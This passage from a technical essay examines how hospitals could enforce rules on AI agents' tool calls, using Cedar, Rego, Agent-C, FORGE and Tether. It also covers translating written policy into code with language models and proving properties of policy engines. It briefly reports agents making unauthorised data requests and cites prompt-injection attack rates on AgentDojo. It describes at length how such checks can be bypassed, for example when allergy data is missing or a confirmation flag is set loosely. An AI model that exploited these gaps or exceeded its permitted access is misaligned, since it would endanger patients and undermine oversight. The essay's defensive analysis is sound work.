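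A missing allergy list has the opposite effect. `allergic` is undefined, and `not` succeeds when the expression after it is undefined, so the third line holds and the engine allows the amoxicillin. The policy treats a patient with no allergy data like a patient with no allergies. Cedar reports an error when it skips its forbid rule, but Rego treats an undefined value as a normal result and gives no warning.

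The author can fix this by adding a line to `allow` that contains only `input.allergies`, which fails if the list is absent. Another option is a separate rule that refuses orders with missing data. Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* includes a rule of this kind for requests without an email address:

```
deny contains "missing email" if not input.email
```

Here `not` helps the hospital because missing data leads to a refusal. But Rego gives the names `allow` and `deny` no built-in meaning, so the policy author must also write the logic that lets a denial override a permission.

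Rego's treatment of lists can mislead authors too. Suppose someone replaces the third line of `allow` with a test that looks for an allergy different from the drug's class:

```
some a in input.allergies
a != input.drug_class
```

For a patient allergic to latex and penicillin, the test passes because the engine finds "latex", which differs from "penicillin". The rule needs the keyword `every` instead of `some`, so that the test passes only if all the allergies differ from "penicillin". Open Policy Agent describes using `some` here as a common mistake. An empty allergy list still passes with `every`.

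Policies written in Rego can also use schemas, but the checker ignores a schema file that a rule refers to unless the developer passes the `--schema` option. By default, an error in a built-in function makes the result of that call undefined, but the caller can make such errors stop the evaluation instead.

### Why one request is not enough

Neither the Cedar rules nor the Rego rules require the agent to read the allergy list first. An agent could read the list and then order amoxicillin in one session, and order it for the same patient without reading the list in another. Both orders would contain the same patient, drug and dose, and the patient's data would also be the same, because reading a record does not change it. An engine that decides only from the request and the patient's data must therefore give both orders the same answer, whatever its rules, because neither input shows whether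 the agent read the list.

The application can supply the missing fact by recording that the agent has read the list and adding `allergiesRead = true` to the context. The Cedar permit rule could then require that value. Strands Agents uses the same approach to limit how often an agent calls a tool, keeping a count outside Cedar and passing it in with each request. But ordinary program code then implements part of the rule, so someone who checks only the Cedar rules cannot tell whether the code sets the value at the right moment.

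Rules about sequence are common, at least in software development. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined the instruction files that developers write for coding agents in public projects, and found that 90% of the projects had at least one rule about the order of actions, such as running the tests before committing code. This is compatible with the small number of such rules in Hong and colleagues' medical policy, because a project needs only one to be counted. A hospital would probably have few of these rules but would still need them.

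### The allergy rule as a state machine

A program can enforce the allergy rule with very little memory. Let R be the set of patients whose allergy lists the agent has received in this session. It starts empty and changes in only one way:

- When an allergy query for patient p returns a list, the program adds p to R.
- The program refuses an order for patient p if p is not in R.

The following trace shows how the rule applies to patient 417. In this example, the doctor has confirmed the order and the list contains only latex.

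| Step | Agent's tool call | R before | Verdict | What happens | R after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order amoxicillin for 417 | empty | Refuse | The order never reaches the record | empty |
| 2 | Read allergies of 417 | empty | Allow | The query times out | empty |
| 3 | Read allergies of 417 | empty | Allow | The list arrives | {417} |
| 4 | Order amoxicillin for 417 | {417} | Allow | The order enters the record | {417} |

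The calls in steps 1 and 4 are identical, but the verdicts differ because R has changed. Step 2 shows why the program must wait for the answer before adding the patient. If it added the patient as soon as the agent sent the query, an agent that gave up after the timeout could place the order without having seen the patient's allergies.

If the program restarts and loses R, it refuses orders until the agent reads the lists again, which is inconvenient but safe. If it loses the count for a call limit, however, the count restarts from zero and the agent can exceed the limit. Strands Agents saves its counts for this reason, and warns that agents sharing one copy of the component will mix up their counts. Sharing R between sessions would be worse, because one agent could order a drug when only another agent had read the list.

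The hospital also has to decide how long a reading stays valid. If a nurse records a penicillin allergy between steps 3 and 4, patient 417 is still in R and the agent is working from an outdated allergy list. The forbid rule would catch the order if the engine fetched fresh data at step 4.

### Rules over the sequence of tool calls

A hospital with many such rules would not want to write a separate program for each. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system with a language for rules about the sequence of an agent's actions. In one example, an online shop's agent must identify a customer before opening an order. The rule names the lookup that must come `before`, and requires that the lookup succeeded, that the order exists and that it belongs to this customer. An allergy rule in the same style could require that the query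 returned a list, so the timeout in step 2 would not satisfy it.

Agent-C keeps a trace of earlier calls with their inputs and results. When the model proposes a new call, the system adds it to the trace and checks whether the longer trace still obeys the rules. It does this with a solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical constraints can all be true at once. If the longer trace breaks a rule, the model has to generate another call.

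In tests on simulated customer service, the checks raised GPT-5's conformance with the policy from 83.7% to 100%, a perfect score that follows from the design. They did not make the agent less useful overall, since the share of tasks it completed also rose, from 66.1% to 70.6%. Some of that gain may arise because a task counts as completed only if the agent followed the policy.

### FORGE and the sources of an action

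When several agents work at once, the order of events does not reliably show what information each agent had. One agent might read the allergy list before another, which never sees it, writes the prescription. A rule that checks only whether the list was read first would allow the prescription.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, address this with a system called FORGE. It records each message, tool call and result as an event, and links the event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Authors write rules in Datalog, a language that computer scientists developed for querying databases. The allergy rule could take this form:

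```
Informed(e, p) :- AllergyResult(e, p).
Informed(e, p) :- DependsOn(e, d), Informed(d, p).
Deny(a) :- Prescribes(a, p), not Informed(a, p).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". An event is informed about patient p if it is the result of an allergy query for p, or if it depends on another informed event. The last line denies a prescription that is not informed. Because the second line refers to itself, it can follow a chain of any length. If one agent reads the allergy list, a second summarises it and a third writes the order from the summary, the order is informed. If the third agent never receives the summary, the engine refuses the order.

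Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false. That is safe in this rule, since a missing reading leads to a denial. But a rule that denies penicillins to allergic patients would not apply if the allergy fact were missing, as in Cedar and Rego. When no rule allows or denies an action, FORGE applies the operator's chosen default, which may be to allow it.

FORGE links two events whenever one might have influenced the other. Palumbo and colleagues call extra links conservative because they can only lead to more blocking. This holds for rules against leaking data, where influence counts against an action, but not for the allergy rule, where an extra link could make an order look informed by the allergy list when it was not. Even a correct link shows only that the list was in the model's input, not that it affected the order.

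Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a group of agents that studies drug side effects. When the access rules were only in the prompt, the agents made 40 unauthorised requests for data from the US Food and Drug Administration in 15 trials. With FORGE they made none, and still reached the right answer in all 15. The team also tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material that agents read. FORGE reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9% of runs, but the agents completed only 62.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 83.7% for the version that relied on prompting.

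### Tether's explicit security state

Tether, a system from Google DeepMind and its collaborators, controls agents that type commands into a computer. It attaches security labels to data and updates them after every action. In an example from *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and then tries the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second, because copying the inventory gave the report the label "sensitive". Tether also tracks the agent's level of privilege and a label for its working memory, which combines the labels of everything the agent has read.

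The same idea could keep patients' records apart. Each label would be the set of patients whose data may have influenced a text, and labels would be combined by taking the union of the sets. Suppose an agent reads patient A's notes, so its memory has the label {A}. It then reads patient B's notes, and the label becomes {A, B}. Any letter it then writes also has the label {A, B}. If a rule allows only text labelled {A} into A's referral, the engine blocks the letter. It would do so even if the agent had used nothing from B's notes, because it cannot check which notes the model used. The hospital could avoid this by starting a new session for each patient.

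In tests with coding agents, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on another. The scope excludes attacks through systems whose data Tether cannot trace in detail, including databases. Tether can only block calls to these systems outright, so a hospital could not use it on a record system without further work. Authors write Tether's rules for Lean, a language in which they can prove statements about the rules.

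### How the languages compare

| Language | What rules can express | Memory | Ease of analysis | Readability for clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Conditions on one request and the data sent with it | None, so the application must supply the history | High, because rules always finish, cannot fetch outside data and cannot affect one another | Good for short rules, but `has` and `unless` need explaining |
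| Rego | Almost any test on structured data, including calls to other services | History must arrive as data | Lower, since a verdict can depend on an outside reply | Fair, though `not` and `some` can mislead |
| Agent-C | The order of tool calls, with conditions on their results | A trace of the session | A solver checks each proposed call | Fair, because `before` is close to ordinary wording |
| FORGE's Datalog | Which events may have influenced an action, across several agents | A graph of linked events | Tools can look for contradictions and redundant rules, but may miss some when rules refer to themselves | Poor without training |
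| Tether | Access rules and the movement of labelled data | Labels on data and on the agent's memory | High for specialists who can write proofs | Poor without training |

The last column is a judgement based on the syntax, not a measurement. For the amoxicillin order, Cedar with the small state machine is probably enough, and the hospital can examine the two parts separately. The heavier systems are worth the extra effort when several agents share a task or when data from one patient must not reach another patient's documents.

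Reviewers can miss a fault in a rule that is easy to read. Cedar's original forbid rule is the easiest version to read, but it fails when the allergy list is missing. A pharmacist comparing it with the correct version might well prefer the faulty one. Reviewers should therefore see the rule's text together with the engine's decisions on sample patients, including one with no allergy list.

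## Translating written policy into code

If a hospital requires a doctor's confirmation before an order and the code omits that requirement, the policy engine will enforce the faulty rule as written. No later step compares the code with the policy manual, so translation is the weakest step in the process. The people who know the policy rarely write policy languages such as Cedar or Rego, so researchers have begun using language models to translate it, an approach called autoformalization.

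### Five kinds of translation error

Suppose the hospital's policy has two sentences. An agent may order an antibiotic for the patient whose chart is open once the treating doctor has confirmed the order. It must never order a drug to which the patient is allergic. A translation can compile and still be wrong in at least five ways:

- Omitted condition: the permit rule compares the patient identifiers but leaves out the confirmation. The amoxicillin goes through before the doctor has agreed to it.
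- Invented rule: the code also refuses any order for a patient with no recorded weight. That might suit children's doses, but the policy doesn't mention it.
- Missing deny: the translator relies on default deny and writes no rule for allergies. But the first sentence permits the order, so a patient with a penicillin allergy gets amoxicillin.
- Wrong scope: "the treating doctor" becomes anyone with the role of doctor, so a colleague on another ward can confirm the order.
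- Ambiguity settled silently: "a drug to which the patient is allergic" could mean the drug itself or any drug of its class. The code compares names, finds that "amoxicillin" differs from "penicillin", and allows the order.

Language models make several of these errors in practice. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, asked Claude to translate access rules into Rego with a single prompt. Of the eight prohibitions they compared, Claude wrote a working denial for three. It dropped the ownership condition, such as a limit to people's "own records", from three of the five rules that had one. They also describe a typical scope error, in which "the assigned nurse" becomes every nurse.

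### A generator and two critics

The attempt closest to hospital work is *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, by three researchers at the company Sondera. A program first derives a Cedar schema from the agent's tool definitions. Gemini 3 Pro then drafts the rules from the schema, the tool descriptions, the agent's instructions and the policy document.

Two critics examine the draft. The hard critic is ordinary software built on Cedar's tools. It checks for faulty syntax, references to anything outside the schema, rules that contradict one another, and vacuous rules, such as a prohibition whose condition can never be true. The soft critic is another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which checks in two passes whether the rules match the text's meaning. The generator revises the draft in response. The Sondera team say in one place that the rules must satisfy both critics for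 this loop to end, and in another that the hard critic alone decides. The difference matters because only the soft critic checks meaning.

The team applied the method to the 88 model-written rules that Hong and colleagues had produced for MedAgentBench. They also had Claude Opus 4.7 copy constraints from Hong and colleagues' tool server, since many of those constraints do not follow from the policy text. They then replayed recorded agent runs through the Cedar engine and counted how many it blocked. The last column below is the total number of runs minus the runs with a write.

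| Tasks | Tools in the recorded runs | Runs blocked | Blocked among runs with a write | Blocked among runs without a write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | GET and POST only ("raw") | 91 of 300 (30.3%) | 89 of 89 | 2 of 211 |
| Ordinary | Purpose-built tools | 173 of 300 (57.7%) | 79 of 84 | 94 of 216 |
| Ordinary | Purpose-built tools with Hong and colleagues' checks ("guarded") | 167 of 300 (55.7%) | 85 of 86 | 82 of 214 |
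| Adversarial | GET and POST only | 36 of 50 (72.0%) | 34 of 34 | 2 of 16 |
| Adversarial | Purpose-built tools | 41 of 50 (82.0%) | 33 of 33 | 8 of 17 |
| Adversarial | Purpose-built tools with Hong and colleagues' checks | 42 of 49 (85.7%) | 32 of 32 | 10 of 17 |

Cedar blocked 55.7% of the guarded runs on ordinary tasks, although none of those runs violated the 23 rules that Hong and colleagues had coded. The Sondera team conclude that their own rules cover more of the policy, and that the blocked runs broke parts of it that the hand-written checks left out.

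### What the block rates can show

The team say they evaluated "enforcement coverage rather than agent utility", so nobody judged which of the blocked calls should have been allowed. We therefore can't tell from the block rate whether the policy was careful or obstructive. A single rule forbidding every write would have blocked 89 of 89 raw runs and 86 of 86 guarded ones, slightly more than the Cedar policy did.

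The ordinary tasks make the result harder to interpret, because they ask for routine work and were not written to provoke violations. Of the 86 guarded runs with a write, only one got past the Cedar rules. The published figures don't show how many of the blocks were wrong. If clinicians reviewed the 86 runs and found 60 acceptable, at least 59 blocks would be wrong, whereas if they found five acceptable, the minimum would be four.

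Replay also cannot show how an agent would respond to a refusal. A live agent could ask the doctor for confirmation and try again, so the 55.7% is not an estimate of how many tasks would fail in use, either.

Some of the team's statements also conflict with their own tables. They say the Cedar block rate is consistently higher than the violation rate that Hong and colleagues measured, but in the raw runs it is lower, at 30.3% against 39% on ordinary tasks and 72% against 78% on adversarial ones. They also say that Cedar cannot block a run without a write, but the subtraction gives 82 blocked runs without writes among the guarded runs alone, and several of the published rules apply to reading.

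Even the claim of wider coverage is uncertain. Of the 39 prohibitions listed in the appendix, 20 copy constraints from Hong and colleagues' server. The other 19 come from 17 of the policy document's 56 clauses, whereas Hong and colleagues wrote checks for 23 of the 88 requirements. These numbers aren't directly comparable because one clause may contain several requirements, and the team give no count that would allow a direct comparison.

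### How the conditions work

The rules in the appendix explain much of the blocking. The base rule permits every action, and the other rules take permissions away. This is the opposite of default deny, so if the generator writes no rule for a hazard, the engine allows the hazardous action.

Two rules fired 416 times each, more than any others. One requires the agent to restate the patient's identity before a write, and the other requires the user to confirm the write. Their counts are identical because both rules check the same true-or-false value, `pending_write_confirmed`. A program outside Cedar sets it to true when the agent has restated the patient's record number and date of birth and the user's latest message contains a confirmation. These are also the only two write rules that name the generic POST tool used in the raw runs, so missing confirmations probably account for most of the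 89 blocks.

The written policy requires confirmation of the exact content of the write. The value covers only the patient's identity and the user's reply, so a doctor could confirm the right patient and the agent could then order 5,000 mg of amoxicillin instead of 500. Of the five errors, this one is an omitted condition.

The two rules also differ when the value is missing. The confirmation rule refuses the write unless the value is present and true. The restatement rule refuses it only if the value is present and false, so the rule has no effect when the value is missing, like the repaired allergy rule that uses `has`. Most of the other rules that depend on the session's history take this weaker form.

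Under the policy's allergy rule, the user must confirm that the patient's allergies have been reviewed before a prescription. A program checks for this confirmation by searching the user's earlier messages for words such as "allergy", "checked" or "none". Neither the agent nor the engine needs to read the patient's allergy list. Depending on the exact search pattern, "I haven't checked her allergies" could count as confirmation. The rule fired three times, while a rule about missing drug codes refused 63 attempted prescriptions. At least 60 attempts therefore seem to have satisfied the allergy condition, and it's unclear whether anyone had reviewed those patients' allergies.

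Other translations were stricter than the text. After a tool error, the policy requires the agent to stop, report the failure and suggest safe next steps. The Cedar version blocks every tool call while the last tool error remains unresolved, and this rule fired 346 times. If a timeout counts as an error, the rule would have blocked the repeat query that fetched the allergy list in the amoxicillin example.

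The code implements "Retrieve only what's needed" as a ban on queries for more than 50 results, which is one way to resolve the ambiguity of "minimum necessary". A comment in the code justifies the limit on the grounds that legitimate queries in the recorded runs usually asked for ten results or fewer. The rule still allows an agent to read 50 results unrelated to its task.

The written policy forbids the agent to mark a referral or test order as urgent unless the user said it was, and one Cedar rule enforces this. Another, copied from Hong and colleagues' server, rejects any stated priority except "stat", the most urgent. Together they reject a routine referral whether the agent marks it "routine" or "stat", and it passes only if the agent leaves the priority blank. The second rule fired 280 times. According to a comment beside it, the rule doesn't follow from the policy text. A hospital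 that adopted this rule set would be enforcing a rule that isn't in any of its own documents.

### What "formally verified" covers

The abstract of *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* calls the output "formally verified policies". The phrase is accurate for a few properties: the rules parse, refer only to things in the schema, and had no contradictions or vacuous rules that the hard critic found. The two priority rules can pass this check because some requests satisfy both, so the rules don't logically contradict each other.

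The soft critic compares the rules with the policy sentences they came from, but its verdict is a model's opinion, not a formal check. The verification also doesn't cover the programs that compute values such as `pending_write_confirmed`. The schema guarantees that this value is true or false, but it doesn't guarantee that a doctor agreed when the value is true.

Some rules also depend on exactly how a request is written. To check that an order names a patient, one rule searches the text of the request for a fixed string in which the patient reference comes directly after the word "subject". If the software that writes the request put another field in between, the rule would refuse a valid order, even though Cedar had evaluated the rule correctly.

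The team warn that rules which are too narrow lead developers to turn protections off. They rely on the soft critic to prevent this, so the most important judgement depends on the component that has no guarantee.

### Agreeing on the meaning first

In *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer approves the meaning of each requirement before the model writes any policy. The model first lists which requests each sentence of the document concerns, then expresses each requirement as one small Cedar condition. The reviewer sees this condition in plain English next to its source sentence and accepts or rejects it. If the document doesn't say whether its list of permitted cases is complete, the system prompts for an answer, so at least this ambiguity is not settled silently.

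Software then combines the approved conditions into two limits. The floor contains the requests that the policy must allow, and the ceiling contains the most that it may allow:

floor ⊆ requests the policy allows ⊆ ceiling

For the amoxicillin policy, the floor would contain every confirmed order for the open chart where the drug isn't on the patient's allergy list. If the policy lists all permitted cases, the ceiling is the same set. If the model then writes a permit rule that doesn't require confirmation, a solver compares the rule with the ceiling for all possible requests and returns a counterexample, such as an unconfirmed order for patient 417. The model must then tighten the rule, because it cannot change the ceiling.

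Vatsa and colleagues tested the system on 200 cases for which they had separately built a correct policy. The system's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the correct one in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three runs didn't finish. In the other 19 cases, the policy satisfied its target but the target was wrong, and in 17 of these the floor required access that the correct policy denies. The method thus moves the remaining errors to the target, where a reviewer may see them, but most of them still grant too much access.

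The difference between AutoCedar and direct generation was larger on the requirements for iTrust, a health record system that researchers often use as a test case. Vatsa and colleagues wrote 208 access requests based on these requirements. AutoCedar's schema could express 181 of the requests, and its policy decided 179 correctly. With direct generation, the schema could express 189, but the policy decided only 51 correctly because broad categories lost distinctions that the rules needed.

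A language model wrote the text of the 200 cases from structured specifications, which makes them clearer than a real policy manual. The reviewer can be a person or another model, and Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet evaluated the system with human reviewers. The design is promising for hospitals mainly because it gives a pharmacist something small to approve, but no one has yet tested whether pharmacists would approve the right things.

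### Tests that share the translator's mistakes

Other systems test the finished code instead. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) splits each sentence into a decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose. A model turns these parts into Rego, which the system compiles and tests. Of 485 access-control statements from an existing dataset, the system accepted 389 as genuine policies, and the translations of 371 of these (95.3%) compiled.

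Of the policies that compiled, 82.2% correctly allowed a permitted request, and 98.9% correctly refused a prohibited one. The refusal rate is less impressive than it looks, because a policy that refused everything would also pass that test. The 82.2% came from tests written by a language model, and it fell to 62.1% when fixed rules generated the tests instead.

The tests come from the same six parts as the policy. If the model misses the doctor's confirmation when it splits the sentence, neither the rule nor the test will include it, so the test will pass. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy recognise this risk and plan to generate the tests independently.

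In their work on structured decomposition, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy added repair steps and compared the system with a single prompt. The system produced correct code for 50.3% of 372 statements, compared with 15.3% for the single prompt. Much of this gap arose because the single prompt returned no code for 295 statements. On the 77 where both methods returned code, the system was correct 90.9% of the time and the single prompt 74.0%. Simple keyword checks helped with the dangerous omissions. For example, if a sentence contains "their own" and the code has no ownership condition, the system sends the code back. With this check, the code for all five rules with an ownership condition kept that condition.

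"Correct" here means that the code compiled, met style rules and passed its tests. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy say that such code may still not match the policy's original meaning, and one repair step makes the difference larger. If a test request that the policy should refuse meets all the conditions of the generated rule, the system treats the test as faulty and changes the request until the rule refuses it. Suppose the rule omits the requirement for a doctor's confirmation, and a test sends an unconfirmed order. The rule allows the order, which exposes the error. The repair step could then change the patient identifier so that the rule refuses the order for that reason, and the test would pass.

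### Where the 9.2% figure comes from

Structural checks on a policy also miss many errors of meaning. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) report in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* that five tests in their earlier system, Text2NGAC, caught only 9.2% of deliberately planted errors. The original Text2NGAC paper shows that this figure applies to one kind of error.

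Text2NGAC translates sentences into Next Generation Access Control, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that represents a policy as a graph. Users and resources are points in the graph, and permissions and prohibitions are links between them. Five tests check that every sentence appears in the graph, that links connect the right types of points, that no permission contradicts a prohibition, that every automatic action has both a trigger and a response, and that nothing appears twice.

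*TEXT2NGAC* (Habib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) planted 918 structural faults in correct graphs, and the tests caught 99.7% of them. In samples of four further kinds of fault, the tests caught 96.7–99.2% of three kinds but only 11 of 120 faults (9.2%) of the fourth. This fourth kind replaced a resource with the larger category that contains it, so that permission to see a patient's identification number became permission to see the whole record. A few of these replacements may not have been true errors, since the source sentence sometimes also supported the broader wording.

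The five tests therefore do not miss nine planted errors in ten, but the fault they do miss, wrong scope, is a serious one for a hospital. It exposes more patient data, and the resulting graph is still well formed. The tests caught 37.7% of all the plausible faults that widened someone's access.

Text2NGAC's measured accuracy also depends on what its output is compared with. The output exactly matched the researchers' own annotations for 97.3–99.6% of sentences. Habib and colleagues later compared the output with the sentences themselves, without knowing which system had produced it, and judged 90.2% faithful. Annotations can share a system's conventions, and a hospital has no annotated copy of its policy manual to check against.

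### Translating the rule back into English

Their newer system gives the model less freedom. For each sentence, the model fills in a template with fields for who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition. A compiler that doesn't use a language model then turns the completed template into the graph. To check the result, the system uses fixed templates to turn each rule back into an English sentence, and a separate model call judges whether the source sentence states that rule. If "the agent may read the patient's identification number" comes back as "the agent may read the patient's record", this check should flag the mismatch. Of the 120 faults, most of which the five structural tests had missed, the check caught 109. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of correct permissions.

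On real output, the system translated 95.7% of 714 sentences faithfully and made errors in the other 31. The check flagged 75 sentences for human review, including 26 of the 31 with errors. Three of the five it missed stayed close to the original wording but dropped a condition, as when the amoxicillin rule loses the doctor's confirmation. A second judge from another model family reduced the misses only from five to four. Habib and colleagues graded the translations themselves, with help from a language model, so the 95.7% depends on their view of what counts as an error.

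A faithfully translated rule can still lose its condition when it is exported. The reference software for the standard cannot check conditions, so the export keeps them only as comments. This affected 98 of 715 permissions. For example, "the agent may order once the doctor has confirmed" would take effect as "the agent may order". Habib and colleagues recommend a stricter export that withholds such permissions and leaves the application to check the condition, using code that someone has to write by hand.

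### What reviewers can catch, and who they are

All these designs end with human review, but none of the studies measured how many errors reviewers find. A reviewer would see the 26 sentences that the back-translation check found and might still approve them. The nearest evidence comes from Vatsa and colleagues, who showed 14 people a specific access request and extracts from two policies. The participants preferred the AutoCedar version in 82 of 98 answers, but choosing the better of two policies for a given request is easier than noticing a fault in a single policy.

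Reviewers may also disagree about what a sentence means. When a second person classified the sentences in the Text2NGAC study as permissions, prohibitions, duties or groupings, agreement was 0.84, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. For duties triggered by an event, such as notifying someone when an order fails, agreement was as low as 0.21 in one document. If two reviewers classify a sentence differently, the hospital should probably rewrite it before anyone translates it into code.

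People are best placed to catch errors that are visible when a rule is set beside its source sentence. A pharmacist who reads "refuse if the drug's name is on the allergy list" will know that amoxicillin is a penicillin, so the comparison has to use the drug's class. A ward doctor will notice that the rule lets any colleague confirm the order. A privacy officer can say whether 50 results is a reasonable limit. None of them needs to read Cedar, provided the plain-English version comes from the code and not from the original policy.

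The same reviewers are likely to miss a missing rule, because they are reading only the rules that were written. To find it, they have to go through the policy manual clause by clause and check which rule covers each one. They can also miss faults that involve several rules. Each of the two priority rules looks harmless alone, and the problem appears only when someone tests them with an ordinary referral.

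Hospitals can't expect clinicians to work out how a program sets `pending_write_confirmed`, or that a search for the word "none" counts as an allergy review. That takes someone who can read the surrounding code and knows what a confirmation looks like on the ward. Larger hospitals may have such people in their clinical informatics teams. A smaller hospital would probably need a pharmacist and an engineer to go through the rules together and identify which event makes each value true. If the vendor keeps the surrounding code private, the hospital can approve the wording of a rule but must rely on the vendor's account of what it tests.

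## Proving properties of the engine and the policy

A pharmacist can check a rule against a few sample patients, but agents may send requests that nobody thought to try. A mathematical proof can cover every possible request. For the amoxicillin order, a hospital might want to establish three claims:

- The engine implements its language correctly, so a forbid rule that applies always blocks the order.
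- The policy has a stated property. For example, it never allows an order that the doctor has not confirmed.
- The stated property is the one the hospital needs.

Once someone has defined the policy language and the property exactly, a proof can show that the engine follows the language's definition and that the policy has the property. Whether the hospital chose the right property can't be proved, because there is no formal definition of what the hospital needs.

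### How Cedar's developers checked the engine

A bug in the engine could affect every rule at once. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that Cedar's developers wrote its core twice to guard against this. One version is a model in Lean that defines correct behaviour, and the other is the production engine, written in Rust. The model has 1,673 lines, while the same components in Rust have 11,579, partly because the Rust code includes optimisations and detailed error messages.

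The team then proved that in the model, a true forbid rule always leads to a refusal, the engine allows nothing without a true permit rule, the order of the rules makes no difference, and evaluation always finishes. In a hospital with thousands of rules, most would concern other patients or staff, so the engine can save time by skipping them when it decides an order for patient 417. A mistake in this step could make it skip the allergy rule. The team also proved that skipping rules this way never changes the decision.

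The proofs take 5,714 lines, most of them about the validator, which checks rules against the schema. Writing the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, including one that could have made it run forever. Cutler and colleagues report that writing the formal definition had already revealed subtle faults in the language's design.

These proofs apply to the Lean model, but customers run the Rust code. The team uses differential random testing to compare the two. A program generates a policy, some data and a request, runs both versions on them, and reports any disagreement. If the Rust engine allows an order that the Lean model denies, at least one of them is wrong.

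The program generates a schema first, then data that fit it, then rules and requests that use those data. If the inputs were purely random, most rules would refer to attributes that don't exist and would test only the error handling. A separate generator produces rules with type errors, such as a comparison between a number and a patient. Each test runs for six hours a day, and most process millions of inputs in that time.

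The team also tests some properties of the Rust code directly, without the model. Together, the two kinds of test found 21 bugs:

| What the test checks | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| The production engine and the model reach the same decision | 6 |
| The production validator and the model reach the same verdict | 4 |
| A rule stays the same after the software prints it and reads it back | 6 |
| A rule stays the same after automatic formatting | 2 |
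| Rules that pass validation run without type errors | 3 |

One of the bugs was in an outside package for reading internet addresses, which the team eventually replaced with its own code.

Tests of printing, formatting and parsing found eight of the 21 bugs. The parser, which turns the text of a rule into the structure that the engine evaluates, has no Lean model. If it misplaced the brackets in the allergy rule, the engine would correctly evaluate a different rule from the one written. The match between the Rust engine and the model also rests on testing, which is strong evidence but not a proof. Disselkoen and colleagues considered verifying the Rust code directly, but found that the available tools could not handle much of Rust's standard library. They could also have put the Lean version into production, but few developers know Lean, and its compiler produces C code that is hard to debug.

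A correct engine can still allow a dangerous order. The proof that a forbid rule always overrides permit rules applies only when the forbid rule evaluates to true, so it does not cover the original allergy rule, which the engine skips when patient 417 has no allergy list. The proof about the validator, as Cutler and colleagues state it, assumes that the data fit the schema and that every entity named in the rule or the request exists in the data.

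Open Policy Agent doesn't seem to have assurance comparable to Cedar's. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) credits both engines with a proof of correctness but describes a verified evaluator only for Cedar. The Open Policy Agent project does not appear to have published a formal model of Rego, so its users rely on conventional testing and on the engine's years of use in cloud systems. Rego would also be harder to model in full because a rule can call an outside service, and a proof would have to allow for any reply.

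### Searching for an unconfirmed order

To prove something about a policy, software can translate the rules into a logical formula and pass it to a solver. The solver either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. This technique is called satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). The "theories" let the formula include numbers, text and sets as well as true-or-false values.

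Cedar's developers built a compiler that does this translation. Disselkoen and colleagues describe it as sound, complete and decidable. This means that if the solver finds no forbidden request, none exists, that any forbidden request it finds is real, and that it can always compute an answer.

The two Cedar rules for the amoxicillin order reduce to this formula, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

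allowed = sameChart ∧ confirmed ∧ ¬allergic

Here `sameChart` means that the order is for the patient whose chart is open, and `allergic` means that the drug's class is on that patient's allergy list. To check that every order needs the doctor's confirmation, an engineer asks for a request that the policy allows although the doctor has not confirmed it:

sameChart ∧ confirmed ∧ ¬allergic ∧ ¬confirmed

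No request can be both confirmed and unconfirmed, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". This proves the property for every patient, drug and agent, including patients not yet admitted.

Now suppose a colleague adds a permit rule so that the agent can renew regular medicines for the patient whose chart is open. An order then needs either a confirmation or the status of a renewal (∨ means "or"):

allowed = sameChart ∧ (confirmed ∨ renewal) ∧ ¬allergic

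When the engineer repeats the question, the solver finds a counterexample in which `sameChart` and `renewal` are true and `confirmed` and `allergic` are false. The policy would therefore allow an unconfirmed renewal for patient 417. The original permit rule has not changed and still looks right, so a reviewer who read only that rule would miss the problem. The counterexample does not show whether the property or the new rule is wrong. If the hospital meant the agent to renew medicines without confirmation, the property needs an exception. Otherwise, the new rule must require confirmation.

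The engineer can use the same method to check whether the policy allows any orders when the allergy list is missing. If the schema makes the list optional, the forbid rule with the `has` test fails this check, because the solver finds a patient without a list. The version with `unless` passes. If the schema requires the list, even the original rule passes, because the solver, like the validator, checks only data that fit the schema.

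A policy that refused every order would pass these checks too, so the hospital also needs to check whether the policy refuses any confirmed order for the open chart when the patient has no recorded allergy to the drug. AutoCedar provides for this check with a floor, the set of requests that a policy must allow.

Some faults are unusual enough that software can look for them without a stated property. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes such checks in a commercial service that controls agents' tool calls. The checks can find a refund rule that applies only to customers who are both "Gold" and "Platinum", which is impossible because each customer has one tier. They can also find a rule that allows a bulk discount if the quantity is at least 100 or below 100, which covers every order. The service also looks for conflicts between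 rules, such as a prohibition on refunds under $500 that completely cancels a permission for refunds under $100. If it finds an error when an administrator attaches a set of rules, it rejects the set and describes the problem.

A hospital could catch similar mistakes this way, such as a rule that applies only to orders that are both "draft" and "signed". These checks would not detect a missing allergy rule, because a policy without one can still be consistent.

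### Comparing two versions of a policy

The same method can show what a change to the policy does. Suppose staff complain that the allergy rule blocks renewals of drugs that patients have taken safely for years. An engineer starts from the original two rules and adds a condition to the forbid rule:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"createMedicationRequest",
  resource
)
when { resource.allergies.contains(context.drugClass) &&
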